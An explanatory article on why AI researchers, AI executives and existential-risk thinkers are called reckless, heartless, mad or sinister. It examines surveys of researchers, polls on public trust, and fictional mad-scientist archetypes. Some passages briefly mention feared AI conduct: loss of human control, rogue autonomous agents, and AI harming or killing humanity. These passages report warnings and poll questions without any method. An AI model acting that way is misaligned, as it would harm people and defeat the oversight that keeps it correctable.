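# Why AI Researchers, Technology Leaders and Existential-Risk Thinkers Are Seen as Dangerous

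## Who is called dangerous, and what are they accused of?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems able to write, program, plan and do research. A handful of companies make the most capable systems, and their leaders and staff have become public figures since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. So have the people who warn that AI could lead to human extinction. Both groups attract a good deal of hostility, and much of it concerns character more than policy. Critics call them reckless, heartless, deranged, cultish, or enemies of the human race.

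Commentators often treat four groups as one. AI scientists research AI at universities or companies. AI executives run the companies; the best known are Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Existential-risk thinkers are writers, researchers and campaigners who argue that AI or some other technology could wipe humanity out or permanently ruin its future. Futurists forecast where technology will lead over decades, and many are transhumanists, who believe people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and death. The differences matter because these people have unequal power. A doctoral student who publishes on image recognition has no say over what OpenAI releases, and a philosopher who writes about extinction may never have trained a model.

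Still, the confusion is understandable, because one person can belong to several groups. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, are AI scientists. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, describes both as prominent researchers who argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation. At OpenAI, Paul Christiano helped develop the method of training on human ratings that made ChatGPT possible. In September 2026, he spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and now writes about AI catastrophe. Axios' *First look* (2026) described a proposal by Kokotajlo and five co-authors to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human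 ability, until 2040. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who brought the term "existential risk" into academic use, also co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. Ray Kurzweil, probably the most famous living futurist, joined Google in 2012.

Many people, including executives, both build AI and warn about it. Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Amodei all signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* (2023), a single sentence that ranks the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

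These groups are lumped together more than their overlap warrants, though. *Will AI really lead to human extinction?* (Kohout, 2026) set out to explain the beliefs behind that September's extinction headlines, under a picture of Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Sam Altman. The headlines had been set off by the resignation of a researcher who was not one of those three.

### Five charges

Insiders themselves make the charge of recklessness. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who resigned, had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. In posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (work on making AI pursue the aims people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade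 above 10%. Hubinger defended Anthropic as trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Other insiders spoke on video to the nonprofit Palisade Research. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters story, quoted an OpenAI engineer who described the companies as racing each other "kind of blindfolded". The executives' answer is that Amodei had published an essay that month urging the industry to slow down, Altman had agreed, and OpenAI said it was holding back a more powerful model. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, found this answer weak and said the companies should just slow down. Judging the charge doesn't require assessing anyone's personality, only knowing what a person believed about the danger, what precautions were available, and which of them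 the person took.

Saying that someone lacks a conscience is a different kind of accusation, because it claims that they know about the danger and do not care. The everyday word for such a person is "sociopath". The technical term is psychopathy, a personality pattern of callousness, manipulation and weak remorse that trained raters assess and that comes in degrees. Supporting the accusation would require such an assessment, or a study comparing a whole group with other people. A harmful decision is not enough, since people with ordinary consciences make harmful decisions out of ambition, competitive pressure or honest error. Professing good intentions does not disprove the accusation either. Drake Thomas, on Anthropic's technical staff, wrote of being willing to burn all that equity for a 1% better chance of survival, and Zeteo asked whether Thomas would still feel that way once the company's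 share sale brought in billions. Both the promise and the jibe are weaker evidence than what people actually give up.

When critics say "mad", they occasionally mean mental illness, which only a clinician who has examined the person could establish. Mostly they mean that the person's beliefs are detached from the facts. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists "untethered from reality" among the accusations that pass between researchers who care mainly about AI's present harms, such as biased decisions, and those who care mainly about extinction. This second charge can be partly tested by examining the arguments and asking how many informed people share the belief. A belief held by a large part of a field may well be wrong, but holding it is poor evidence of madness.

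Fanaticism concerns how someone holds a belief, so a conclusion is not fanatical just because it is alarming. The same catalogue includes "pseudo-religious" and TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, longtermism (roughly, the view that the far future matters enormously) and five other movements. Some critics use it to argue that worry about extinction is rooted in eugenics. The researchers they accuse call this unfair. They say, with some justification, that it conflates separate ideas and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe. Fanaticism can be judged from behaviour, by whether people revise forecasts that fail, let members of their group disagree and stay, and rule out violence and deceit.

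The last charge is that these people secretly want the human species replaced, reduced or ruled. Proving this would require documents, testimony or financial records showing that their real purpose differs from their stated one. A transhumanist who publishes a book in favour of merging with machines may have a plan, but is not hiding it. A milder charge is that talk of extinction is marketing, because a product that could end the world sounds worth buying. Coxon and Thomas both denied this. Bristow and colleagues treat the story's value to companies as a real complication, but that value doesn't show the fear is insincere, since a company can profit from a fear its staff sincerely feel.

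Critics tend to make several of these charges at once, even though some conflict with one another. Recklessness means risking an outcome one does not want, so the charge does not fit someone accused of plotting against humanity. And if the warnings are a sales pitch, the people who make them are hardly fanatics about them.

### What AI researchers say about themselves

A team at University College London (UCL) suspected that the few AI scientists most people have heard of, perhaps five, were unrepresentative of the rest. In June and July 2024 it surveyed researchers who had recently published AI papers. It analysed 4,260 responses from people working in about 92 countries, roughly three quarters of them in universities or research organisations. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation first published the results in March 2025 as *Visions, values, voices* (2025). According to Tech Brew's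 *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, the team wrote that researchers' varied views were "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people", including company leaders, evangelists for the technology and self-proclaimed experts. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) made the same complaint a year later in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. Both publications use the same survey, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

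The researchers surveyed seem optimistic about AI, and their fears seem fairly ordinary. Some 54% saw more benefits than risks, 33% saw a balance, and 9% saw more risks. In a 2023 survey of the British public, 28% saw more risks. Researchers and the public named the same top three harms: disinformation, use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. Four in ten researchers disagreed that AI should advance as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed. Two thirds agreed that those who create AI systems should be accountable for their real-world effects. These answers suggest that the profession is not indifferent to consequences, but the evidence is weak because people flatter themselves in surveys.

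The most widely reported result came from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of 3,718 answers, 10.6% concerned malicious use, 9.9% misuse, 8.8% misinformation, 7.1% jobs and 3.4% existential risk. Some of the AI scientists who responded shared the suspicion of AI executives. One complained that AI is "owned and governed by people who are only interested in money and power".

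The question asked for only one top worry, so the 97% of researchers who did not name extinction may still take it seriously. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, warned in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group had named the control or alignment of advanced AI. A survey that asked for probabilities gives a very different impression. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers in October 2023 to put a probability on outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median answer was 5% on most wordings and 10% on one. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance.

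Both results can be true, because people can take the risk of a catastrophe seriously and still worry more about immediate problems. The survey by Grace and colleagues also found that 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any other scenario.

The two teams dispute each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the 2023 survey came from an organisation focused on existential risk and treated researchers as forecasters, which hides how uncertain they are. Katja Grace replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that 15% of those invited had taken part, against 4% for the UCL survey, that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave the same 5% median. (The UCL paper reports a 7.6% response rate, but that counts every questionnaire started; 4,260 out of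 99,516 invitations is 4.3%.) Grace has the stronger argument on sampling, but the critics have a case about how much a figure like 5% is worth, and Grace concedes that such numbers are rough estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* also found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had limited exposure to the core ideas of AI safety, so their answers are good evidence of what the profession thinks but much weaker evidence of how dangerous AI is.

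This already weakens the charge of madness considerably. Many published researchers took extinction seriously in 2023, even if few put it first. Both surveys predate the AI advances of 2025 and 2026, so opinion may have changed since. In 2023, 35% of those Grace and colleagues asked said slower progress would make them most optimistic. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The questions differ, so the gap between the two figures does not measure a trend.

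### What different kinds of evidence can show

The right way to measure how many people believe something is a probability survey, in which pollsters select respondents by chance and each member of the population has a known likelihood of being picked. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, presented one from the AP-NORC Center, whose panel comes from randomly selected US households. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported its main finding, that 64% of US adults chose "too fast" and 8% "too slow". This is solid evidence about attitudes to the pace of AI, but not about attitudes to AI scientists or executives, which pollsters have to ask about separately. The surveys of researchers are less reliable because most of the people invited never answered. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the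 AI company Hugging Face, ignored an invitation to the 2023 survey and suggested, in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that such surveys attract people "keen to have their voices heard".

An experiment can show that one thing causes another by randomly assigning participants to groups, treating the groups differently in only one respect and comparing the results. Grace and colleagues ran one inside their survey. They asked some respondents how many years it would be until machines had a 50% chance of outdoing humans at every task, and asked others how likely this was by certain fixed dates. The first wording produced an estimate of 17 years and the second 34. Because respondents were assigned a wording at random, the wording caused the difference. Experiments on how people judge scientists work the same way, but they don't necessarily show how common a judgement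 is outside the laboratory.

Content analysis means sorting texts into categories by set rules and counting them. It can establish how often newspapers use a certain image, or how many posts contain an insult, but not whether readers believed what they read. The results also depend heavily on the categories. The UCL team used this method on its free-text answers, and its headline figure could have been as high as 7% if it had merged "existential risk" with "alignment and control".

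A viral comment shows only that somebody wrote it and that many people may have seen it. The replies to it are not a representative sample of the public, however many there are. When Zeteo reproduced Coxon's best-known post, it had 24.1 million views and 1,320 replies, or about one reply for every 18,000 views. The people who replied chose to do so, presumably because they felt strongly. Some may have replied several times or posted under a false identity, and the site's ranking system determined which replies visitors saw first. Petition signers also choose to take part. The 1,171 signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* show how many employees were willing to sign, but not what the colleagues who did not sign think.

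## What do surveys show about trust in AI scientists and executives?

Polls about AI researchers are much rarer than polls about AI. The most detailed one comes from communication researchers connected with the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compares Americans' answers to the same questions about AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general.

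### AI scientists

The respondents came from a national probability panel of US adults. In February 2025, 1,716 of them took part, and 1,555 had done so a year earlier. The ratings of climate scientists date from November 2023. Respondents marked how far they agreed with 13 statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some of the statements are unflattering, for instance that the scientists cut corners, and for those the scoring runs the other way. A higher number therefore always means a better opinion, and 3 is the midpoint. The statements fall under five factors: credibility, prudence, freedom from bias, benefit and self-correction. These were the averages in February 2025:

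| Factor | Item | AI science | Science in general | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 0.26 |
| Credibility | Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 0.59 |
| Credibility | Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 0.52 |
| Prudence | Do not feel superior | 2.70 | 2.75 | 0.05 |
| Prudence | Do not cause unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 0.52 |
| Prudence | Do not cut corners | 2.80 | 2.91 | 0.11 |
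| Freedom from bias | Unbiased in their area | 2.79 | 3.24 | 0.45 |
| Freedom from bias | Overcome their biases | 2.77 | 3.19 | 0.42 |
| Benefit | Benefit the country | 3.37 | 3.87 | 0.50 |
| Benefit | Benefit me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 0.54 |
| Self-correction | Catch mistakes | 3.22 | 3.37 | 0.15 |
| Self-correction | Take responsibility | 2.85 | 2.96 | 0.11 |
| Self-correction | Prevent fraud | 3.11 | 3.17 | 0.06 |

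Respondents apparently think AI scientists are good at their jobs. AI scientists score highest on competence, and the gap there is about half the size of the gaps for trustworthiness and shared values. Respondents' doubts are about what these scientists want and what their work will lead to. Experiments on stereotypes of scientists offer one possible reason the public credits scientists with ability more readily than with good values.

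AI scientists score lowest, at 2.33, on unintended consequences, and Walter and colleagues single this item out as what drives the poor overall rating. It is a little less convincing as an explanation of why AI scientists rate below scientists in general, because scientists in general also score badly on it, and AI scientists fall further behind them on trustworthiness and on benefit to the respondent. The gap is widest on unintended consequences only in the comparison with climate scientists, where it is 0.66.

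AI scientists score within 0.11 of scientists in general on the four items closest to an accusation of bad character: feeling superior, cutting corners, dodging responsibility and letting fraud through. Americans rate scientists poorly on modesty, but they seem to find AI scientists no more arrogant than the rest. These results make it harder to read the study as public agreement that AI scientists are reckless people. The unintended-consequences item doesn't support suspicions of a hidden plan either, because unintended consequences are unplanned.

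Averages also do not show how opinions vary. A mean of 2.97 for trustworthiness could come from a public that is mostly indifferent or from one that is evenly divided between trust and distrust. The survey also cannot show whom respondents had in mind. When asked about an "AI scientist", one person may think of a university researcher and another of an executive such as Sam Altman.

Opinions did not change significantly between February 2024 and February 2025, although many more Americans were using the technology by then. Walter and colleagues take this as a sign that the negativity is more than a passing panic about something new, though one year is a short time to test that.

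Political ideology explained very little of how people rated AI scientists. Liberals rated all three kinds of scientist more favourably than conservatives did, but the difference was 1.32 points for climate science, 0.85 for science in general and 0.28 for AI in 2025, down from 0.48 in 2024. Ideology accounted for 31% of the variation in ratings of climate science but 2% for AI science. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, Dror Walter concluded that "AI has not been politicized in the U.S., at least not yet."

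What people read and watch did not predict much more. Walter and colleagues' model, which combined ideology with eight kinds of media exposure, accounted for 49% of the variation in opinions of climate science, 38% for science in general and 7% for AI science in 2025 (down from 17% in 2024). In 2025 only use of centrist news outlets and social media had a statistically significant link with opinions of AI science, and heavier users of each were slightly more favourable. The study therefore does not support the idea that social media turn people against AI scientists, but it can't rule it out, because heavy users probably differ from other people in age and in their liking for technology.

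The researchers measured media exposure in March 2023, nearly two years before the last round of ratings. Media habits may have changed in that time, which would weaken any link between exposure and opinions. But the same measurements predicted opinions of science in general about as well in 2025 as in 2024, so outdated data is unlikely to be the whole reason the link is so weak for AI.

A separate University of Wisconsin-Madison survey found similar views of AI's consequences. In *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 US adults in October 2025 what using AI in science and technology would do. Of these, 69.5% agreed at least somewhat that it would have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7% that it would have valuable ones, so many people evidently expect both. More respondents thought AI would make life better for the average person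 (45.4%) than thought it would make life worse (34.9%). Although the public is wary, 61.2% supported research involving AI.

### Executives as a group

Executives do worse. In November 2026 the Pew Research Center asked Americans how much confidence they had in various groups to act in the public's best interests. Ludwig (2026), in *Key finding*, reports 33% for technology company leaders, and *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026) reports 32% for elected officials, so the two groups share last place. Ludwig slightly overstates the result by describing technology leaders' score as lower than the other groups'. Only 4% had a great deal of confidence in technology leaders, 29% had a fair amount, 45% had little and 22% had none. The military scored 75%, the police 71%, religious leaders 56% and journalists 52%.

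The most useful comparison is with business leaders. Pew asked a random half of its sample about technology leaders and the other half about business leaders; 33% expressed confidence in technology leaders and 38% in business leaders. The margin of error is 2.6 points for the first figure and presumably about the same for the second, so the five-point gap, though small, is probably real. Most of the low confidence in technology leaders seems to reflect Americans' low confidence in business leaders generally.

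*Americans' confidence in scientists* (Kikuchi, 2026) reports from another Pew survey that most Americans trust scientists to act in the public's best interests, although fewer do than before the COVID-19 pandemic. It is unclear how AI scientists would rate on this measure, though the Annenberg results suggest they would rate below other scientists. The Annenberg panel did not rate executives, so its results don't show how much trust in AI scientists differs from trust in AI executives.

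Pew's question covers the heads of every kind of technology company. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released at the end of September, asked specifically about the leaders of AI companies. 3% had a lot of trust in them, 21% had some, 29% had not so much and 45% had none at all. The share with at least some trust, 24%, is not far below Pew's 33%, but the share with no trust at all is about twice Pew's 22%. Perhaps people feel more strongly about AI companies than about technology companies in general. Some of the gap might also be because the questions differ, because Quinnipiac polls by telephone and Pew mostly online, or because Quinnipiac's results came out just after a round of public warnings about rogue AI agents.

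People seem to trust companies more than the people who run them. In YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), a survey from February and March, 47% trusted technology companies a great deal or somewhat to use technology responsibly, and 46% did not. For the US government, 37% did. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) gave AI companies a net score of -14 for using AI responsibly. Large technology companies (-18), news organisations (-22) and Hollywood (-27) scored even lower, and respondents gave positive scores only to themselves, their families and their friends. These figures do not prove that leaders are less popular than their firms, because using technology responsibly is a narrower task than acting in the public's best interests.

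The distrust dates back to at least August 2023, when 82% of voters in a YouGov poll did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. That was within a year of ChatGPT's release and well before the alarms of 2026. The poll is listed by Public Citizen, a campaign group that favours regulating AI, and campaign groups pick polls that suit them. People may also reject self-regulation for any industry.

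### Executives by name

Many respondents have never heard of the people a survey names, a problem that questions about groups avoid. The polling firm Verasight handled this well in April 2026, when it asked 2,000 US adults for their opinions of several technology executives and let them answer that they were not familiar with the person.

Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) reports that 27.8% of respondents viewed Altman, the head of OpenAI, unfavourably (16.6% very, 11.2% somewhat) and 17.7% viewed him favourably (6.3% very, 11.4% somewhat). Among the 45.5% who had an opinion either way, 61% viewed him unfavourably. Another 23.9% of respondents had no leaning, and 30.6% did not know who he was.

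Among Americans with an opinion of Altman, 61% dislike him, but they make up fewer than three in ten of all Americans. The second figure is the right one for how widespread the dislike is. A headline that gives the 61% without saying it covers only people with an opinion would be misleading.

The same calculation gives quite different results for other executives. Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026) found opinion of the Anthropic chief almost evenly divided. Verasight's *Americans have a negative view of Elon Musk* (2026) found that practically everyone knows of Musk and nearly half dislike him. Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Jensen Huang is* (2026) found that more people liked than disliked the head of the chipmaker Nvidia that April.

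| Executive | Favourable | Unfavourable | Neither | Not familiar | Unfavourable, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 34.1% | 47.3% | 16.2% | 2.4% | 58% |
| Sam Altman | 17.7% | 27.8% | 23.9% | 30.6% | 61% |
| Dario Amodei | 12.5% | 13.3% | 24.0% | 50.2% | 52% |
| Jensen Huang | 18.0% | 11.9% | 25.3% | 44.7% | 40% |

The last column is less precise than the others because it leaves out everyone without an opinion. For Amodei, it covers roughly 500 people and has a margin of error above four points, so 52% is within the margin of error of an even split. For Altman, it covers about 900 people, and the negative majority is clear. Verasight recruits part of its panel through online targeting, so its sample is not purely probability-based.

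The results were much bleaker in an August 2026 poll by CNBC and the research firm Generation Lab, which asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 about nine figures from the industry. Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, quoted the question as "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" At least 65% of respondents distrusted each of the nine. TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* reported the most distrust for Alex Karp, chief executive of the data company Palantir, at 81%, followed by Palantir's chairman Peter Thiel at 79%, and Amodei and Google's Sundar Pichai at 75% each. Altman was at 69%, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella had the lowest distrust, at 65%.

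The question format probably explains why three quarters of young adults distrust Amodei when half of all adults don't know his name. TechSpot published the share who trusted each person, and the trust and distrust figures add up to about 100% every time (31% and 69% for Altman, 24% and 75% for Amodei), so "don't know" was apparently not an option. People who have to say whether they trust a technology boss they have never heard of with AI will sensibly say no.

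The 75% distrust figure for Amodei in the CNBC poll is compatible with a public that has barely formed a view of him. If everyone unfamiliar with him answered "don't trust" and everyone else divided evenly, as in Verasight's survey, the total would also be 75% (50% plus 25%). The same assumption gives about 73% for Altman, close to the actual 69%. For Musk it gives only about 59% against an actual 70%, so young people do seem harsher on him than adults as a whole. This rough calculation doesn't prove that respondents answered this way, and the two surveys covered different age groups.

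Respondents do admit ignorance when given the option. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) asked 2,187 registered voters which companies they had heard of and included an invented one, Moros. Only 1.8% said they had heard of Moros, while 74% had heard of OpenAI, 47% of Anthropic, and at least 92% of each of the five big technology firms. Voters aged 18 to 30 knew the AI companies better than voters over 65 did, which is a reason to think that somewhat fewer than half of CNBC's respondents were unfamiliar with Amodei.

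This age group distrusts AI executives, but it also distrusts nearly everyone else with power. *Youth poll* (Talev, 2026) reported on a separate Generation Lab survey of 18- to 34-year-olds from about the same time. In that survey, 48% called the national economy poor, 66% disapproved of President Trump's performance, and more people trusted neither party on the cost of living than trusted either one. Generation Lab's chief executive, Cyrus Beschloss, described respondents as "kind of thumbs-down on everything".

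### Is opinion splitting along party lines?

The Annenberg finding of little politicisation dates from February 2025, and for companies it may already be out of date. In 2026 Axios and the Harris Poll published their annual reputation ranking of the 100 most visible companies in America. OpenAI's score had been 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, but by 2026 the gap was 12 points. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta, TikTok and X also widened, but Anthropic's was only 1 point. Anthropic ranked 15th overall and OpenAI 68th.

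The Harris Poll (2026) attributes the change to Democrats' worries about jobs and concentrated power and to the Trump administration's embrace of AI. This is plausible because Anthropic, which had refused the administration's request to lift safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, did not gain the Republican tilt that its competitors did.

These numbers are less reliable than a ranking makes them look, however. About 325 people rated each company, and each party's score comes from only some of them. People also rated only companies they said they knew. Since Alvarez and colleagues found Democrats 20 points more likely than Republicans to have heard of Anthropic, the Republicans who rated it were probably unusually attentive.

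In other surveys, the gap between parties depends on the question. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 50% of employed Democrats worried about losing their job or hours to AI, compared with 32% of employed Republicans. But in the Wisconsin survey of October 2025, 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans put AI's risk to society in the top two categories. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that Republicans were the group most likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, but their trust had also fallen the most in a year, from 41% to 35%. Among all adults, it fell from 31% to 27%.

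So the parties differ over who benefits from AI and whether to trust the firms, but they share much of the worry about the technology. The direction of the gap has also changed since the Annenberg panel, in which liberals thought slightly better of AI scientists than conservatives did, by a margin that was already shrinking. The two findings could both hold, because one is about companies and the other is about scientists. Asking the Annenberg questions again would show whether the partisan divide now extends to scientists.

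### AI itself, and human survival

Americans gave more negative than positive answers about AI itself in all five recent probability surveys collected in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026). In the Pew survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021. Many people chose a middle option, though, including 37% in the Pew survey and the 52% in Gallup's who thought AI did equal amounts of harm and good.

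Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports a less negative result. In early October, 46% of respondents had a favourable view of AI, up from 42% the month before, and 45% had an unfavourable view, down from 51%. People asked whether they view AI favourably may think of the chatbot they use every week, whereas Pew asks how they feel about AI spreading through daily life, which they can dread even if they like the chatbot.

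The Quinnipiac University Poll asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. It found that 73% were concerned (38% very and 35% somewhat), while 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. Because the question asked only what AI "could potentially" do, people could say they were concerned without expecting AI to kill them, or even thinking it likely. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so, which is the central fear of existential-risk thinkers.

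Nearly all these figures come from the United States. The British survey that the UCL team used for comparison covered the technology, not its makers. Trust in business and government varies a lot between countries, and most of these executives head American companies caught up in American politics, so Pew's 33% may not hold in Britain, let alone in India or China.

### Distrust and danger

These surveys asked about trust, confidence, favourability, reputation, competence and values. None asked whether AI scientists or executives are dangerous people, or whether they are mad, heartless or lacking a conscience. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?* (2026) was still asking about trustworthiness in November 2026. The commentary goes further than the data. Wilkins described the answers to a question about acting responsibly as young people "hating"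 AI executives. TechSpot introduced the same results with the claim that chief executive is the job most likely to attract people with psychopathic or sociopathic traits, though the respondents had expressed no view on that.

People can distrust a chief executive without thinking that person is dangerous. They may believe the company's interests differ from the public's, think the job is too hard for anyone, or not recognise the name. Only a third of Americans have confidence in elected officials, but hardly anyone concludes that the other two thirds think their representatives are psychopaths. People can also trust an institution that is dangerous, and three quarters have confidence in the military. Most people want AI companies to be supervised, which is the ordinary remedy for firms they don't trust to police themselves. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported making AI companies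 meet independent safety standards even if this slows development.

Of the surveys, the Wisconsin study came closest to measuring moral condemnation. Eom and colleagues found that 59.4% agreed at least somewhat that using AI in science and technology would cross boundaries that should never be crossed. They also found that 26.5% agreed that creating AI is wrong regardless of the potential benefits, while 49.5% disagreed. The survey didn't ask about the people who create AI. Some respondents who consider the work wrong must think badly of those who do it, but many people consider an occupation wrong without believing that the people in it are sick or cruel.

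To find out how common the harsher beliefs are, a pollster would have to ask about them directly, for example whether AI executives know their products could do great harm and do not care. The question would need a "don't know" option. The pollster would also need to ask it about a comparison group, such as the heads of oil or drug companies, because a high figure for AI executives might only reflect a low opinion of rich people.

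These polls do not cover existential-risk thinkers or futurists, except for executives who are also in those groups. The 73% who worry about human survival show that most Americans do not consider the thinkers' subject absurd. However, people who share this fear may still dislike or disbelieve those who keep raising it.

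## Why are scientists so easily imagined as cold, amoral or mad?

Americans in the Annenberg survey rated AI scientists well for competence but badly for the unintended consequences of their work. Writers were creating brilliant scientists who couldn't control the results of their work long before computers existed. Psychologists have since tested how much people see real scientists this way. Most of their experiments concern scientists in general, so they explain attitudes to AI researchers only indirectly.

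### Faust, Frankenstein and Strangelove

Good scientists are a minority in Western literature, according to Haynes (2003). *From alchemy to artificial intelligence* sorts fictional scientists into seven types: the evil alchemist, the noble scientist who saves society, the fool, the unfeeling researcher, the adventurer, the mad and unscrupulous scientist, and the helpless scientist who cannot control the results of their work.

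This image of scientists goes back to the alchemists, who promised gold, long life and even a homunculus, a tiny artificial human being. Pope John XXII denounced them as tricksters and counterfeiters. They worked in secret and wrote in private symbols, partly to escape persecution. Haynes (2006), in *The Alchemist in Fiction*, argues that novelists later gave chemists and physicists the same secrecy and obscure language.

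The Faust legend is based on a real man, probably Georg Faust, a travelling conjuror and alchemist born around 1480. In the legend, he makes a pact with the devil and dies gruesomely. A German book of 1587 treats this as a religious lesson. Christopher Marlowe's play *Doctor Faustus*, published in 1604, tells much the same story but presents Faust's ruin as the waste of a gifted man. Later writers have chosen between these versions, and Haynes thinks the choice depends on how highly a society values free inquiry compared with obedience.

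Victor Frankenstein, in Mary Shelley's 1818 novel, is more reckless than malicious. He builds a living creature out of parts of corpses and expects a new species to bless him for it. But he works alone, leaves his family's letters unanswered, and runs away as soon as the creature opens its eyes. It later kills his brother, his best friend and his bride. Haynes groups robots with the homunculus because people make both by intellect alone and hope to enslave them. AI therefore fits this old plot unusually well.

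Dr Strangelove, the nuclear strategist in Stanley Kubrick's Cold War comedy, brought the figure into the age of weapons that could destroy civilisation. His alleged model was the physicist Edward Teller. Fiction mixes easily with the reputations of real scientists. Haynes also quotes Enrico Fermi, who worked on the atomic bomb, as brushing aside moral scruples because "the thing is beautiful physics", but the source cited is Pearl Buck's novel *Command the Morning*.

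Mad scientists or their creations were the villains in about a third of horror films from 1931 to 1984, according to a count by Andrew Tudor cited in the essay *Science and literature*, but horror films need villains. Peter Weingart and colleagues found many benevolent scientists in the 222 films they studied, though these were often naive and easy for powerful interests to manipulate. The essay also describes a newer kind of novel, "lab-lit", whose scientists have families, money troubles and ethical worries like anyone else. Gligorić, van Kleef and Rutjens (2022), in *Social evaluations of scientific occupations*, conclude from earlier research that the idea of the deranged, evil scientist has become less prominent.

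Haynes thinks the figure survives because people fear specialised knowledge and the power it gives to a few. *Science and literature* quotes a similar explanation from Spencer Weart, who wrote that many fears about science "are concerns about the social system" and come from people who feel they have no control over the decisions. This is plausible for AI, where a few companies decide what to release, but it is still an interpretation. A character's fame doesn't show what readers believe about real people.

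### A serial killer who may be a scientist

Rutjens and Heine (2016) tested the association directly in *The Immoral Landscape?*. They ran ten studies with 2,328 Americans recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

The first seven studies relied on the conjunction fallacy, the common mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In one study, participants read about a man who had killed five homeless people and buried them in his basement. They then chose whether it was more probable that the man was a sports fan, or that he was a sports fan and a scientist. The first answer is always correct, because every sports fan who is a scientist is also a sports fan.

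People tend to choose the second answer anyway when the added detail seems to suit the story. Rutjens and Heine therefore varied the detail between participants. Some read "a scientist", "a cell biologist" or "an experimental psychologist", others "an atheist", and the rest a control label such as "a teacher" or "a lawyer". If more people make the mistake with "scientist" than with "teacher", they apparently find a scientist a better fit for the crime. This method has the advantage that participants don't have to say outright that scientists are murderers.

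| Act in the story | Scientists | Control groups | Atheists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial murder | 34.8% | 17.3% | 62.0% |
| Serial murder, repeated | 30.4% | 14.4% | 33.3% |
| Consensual incest | 25.4% | 6.1% | 60.5% |
| Sex with a dead animal | 64.2% | 18.0% | 42.9% |
| Sex with a dead animal, repeated | 47.4% | 23.2% | 51.3% |
| Cheating at cards | 3.4% | 4.6% | 34.1% |
| Mocking an obese woman and kicking a dog | 6.1% | 9.6% | 51.4% |

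The percentages are the shares of participants who made the mistake, so the first row does not mean that a third of Americans think scientists are killers. The important figure is the gap between scientists and the control groups, which was 17.5 points for serial murder and 16 points when Rutjens and Heine repeated the study. For cheating and abuse, the share was slightly lower for scientists than for the controls, but the difference was not significant.

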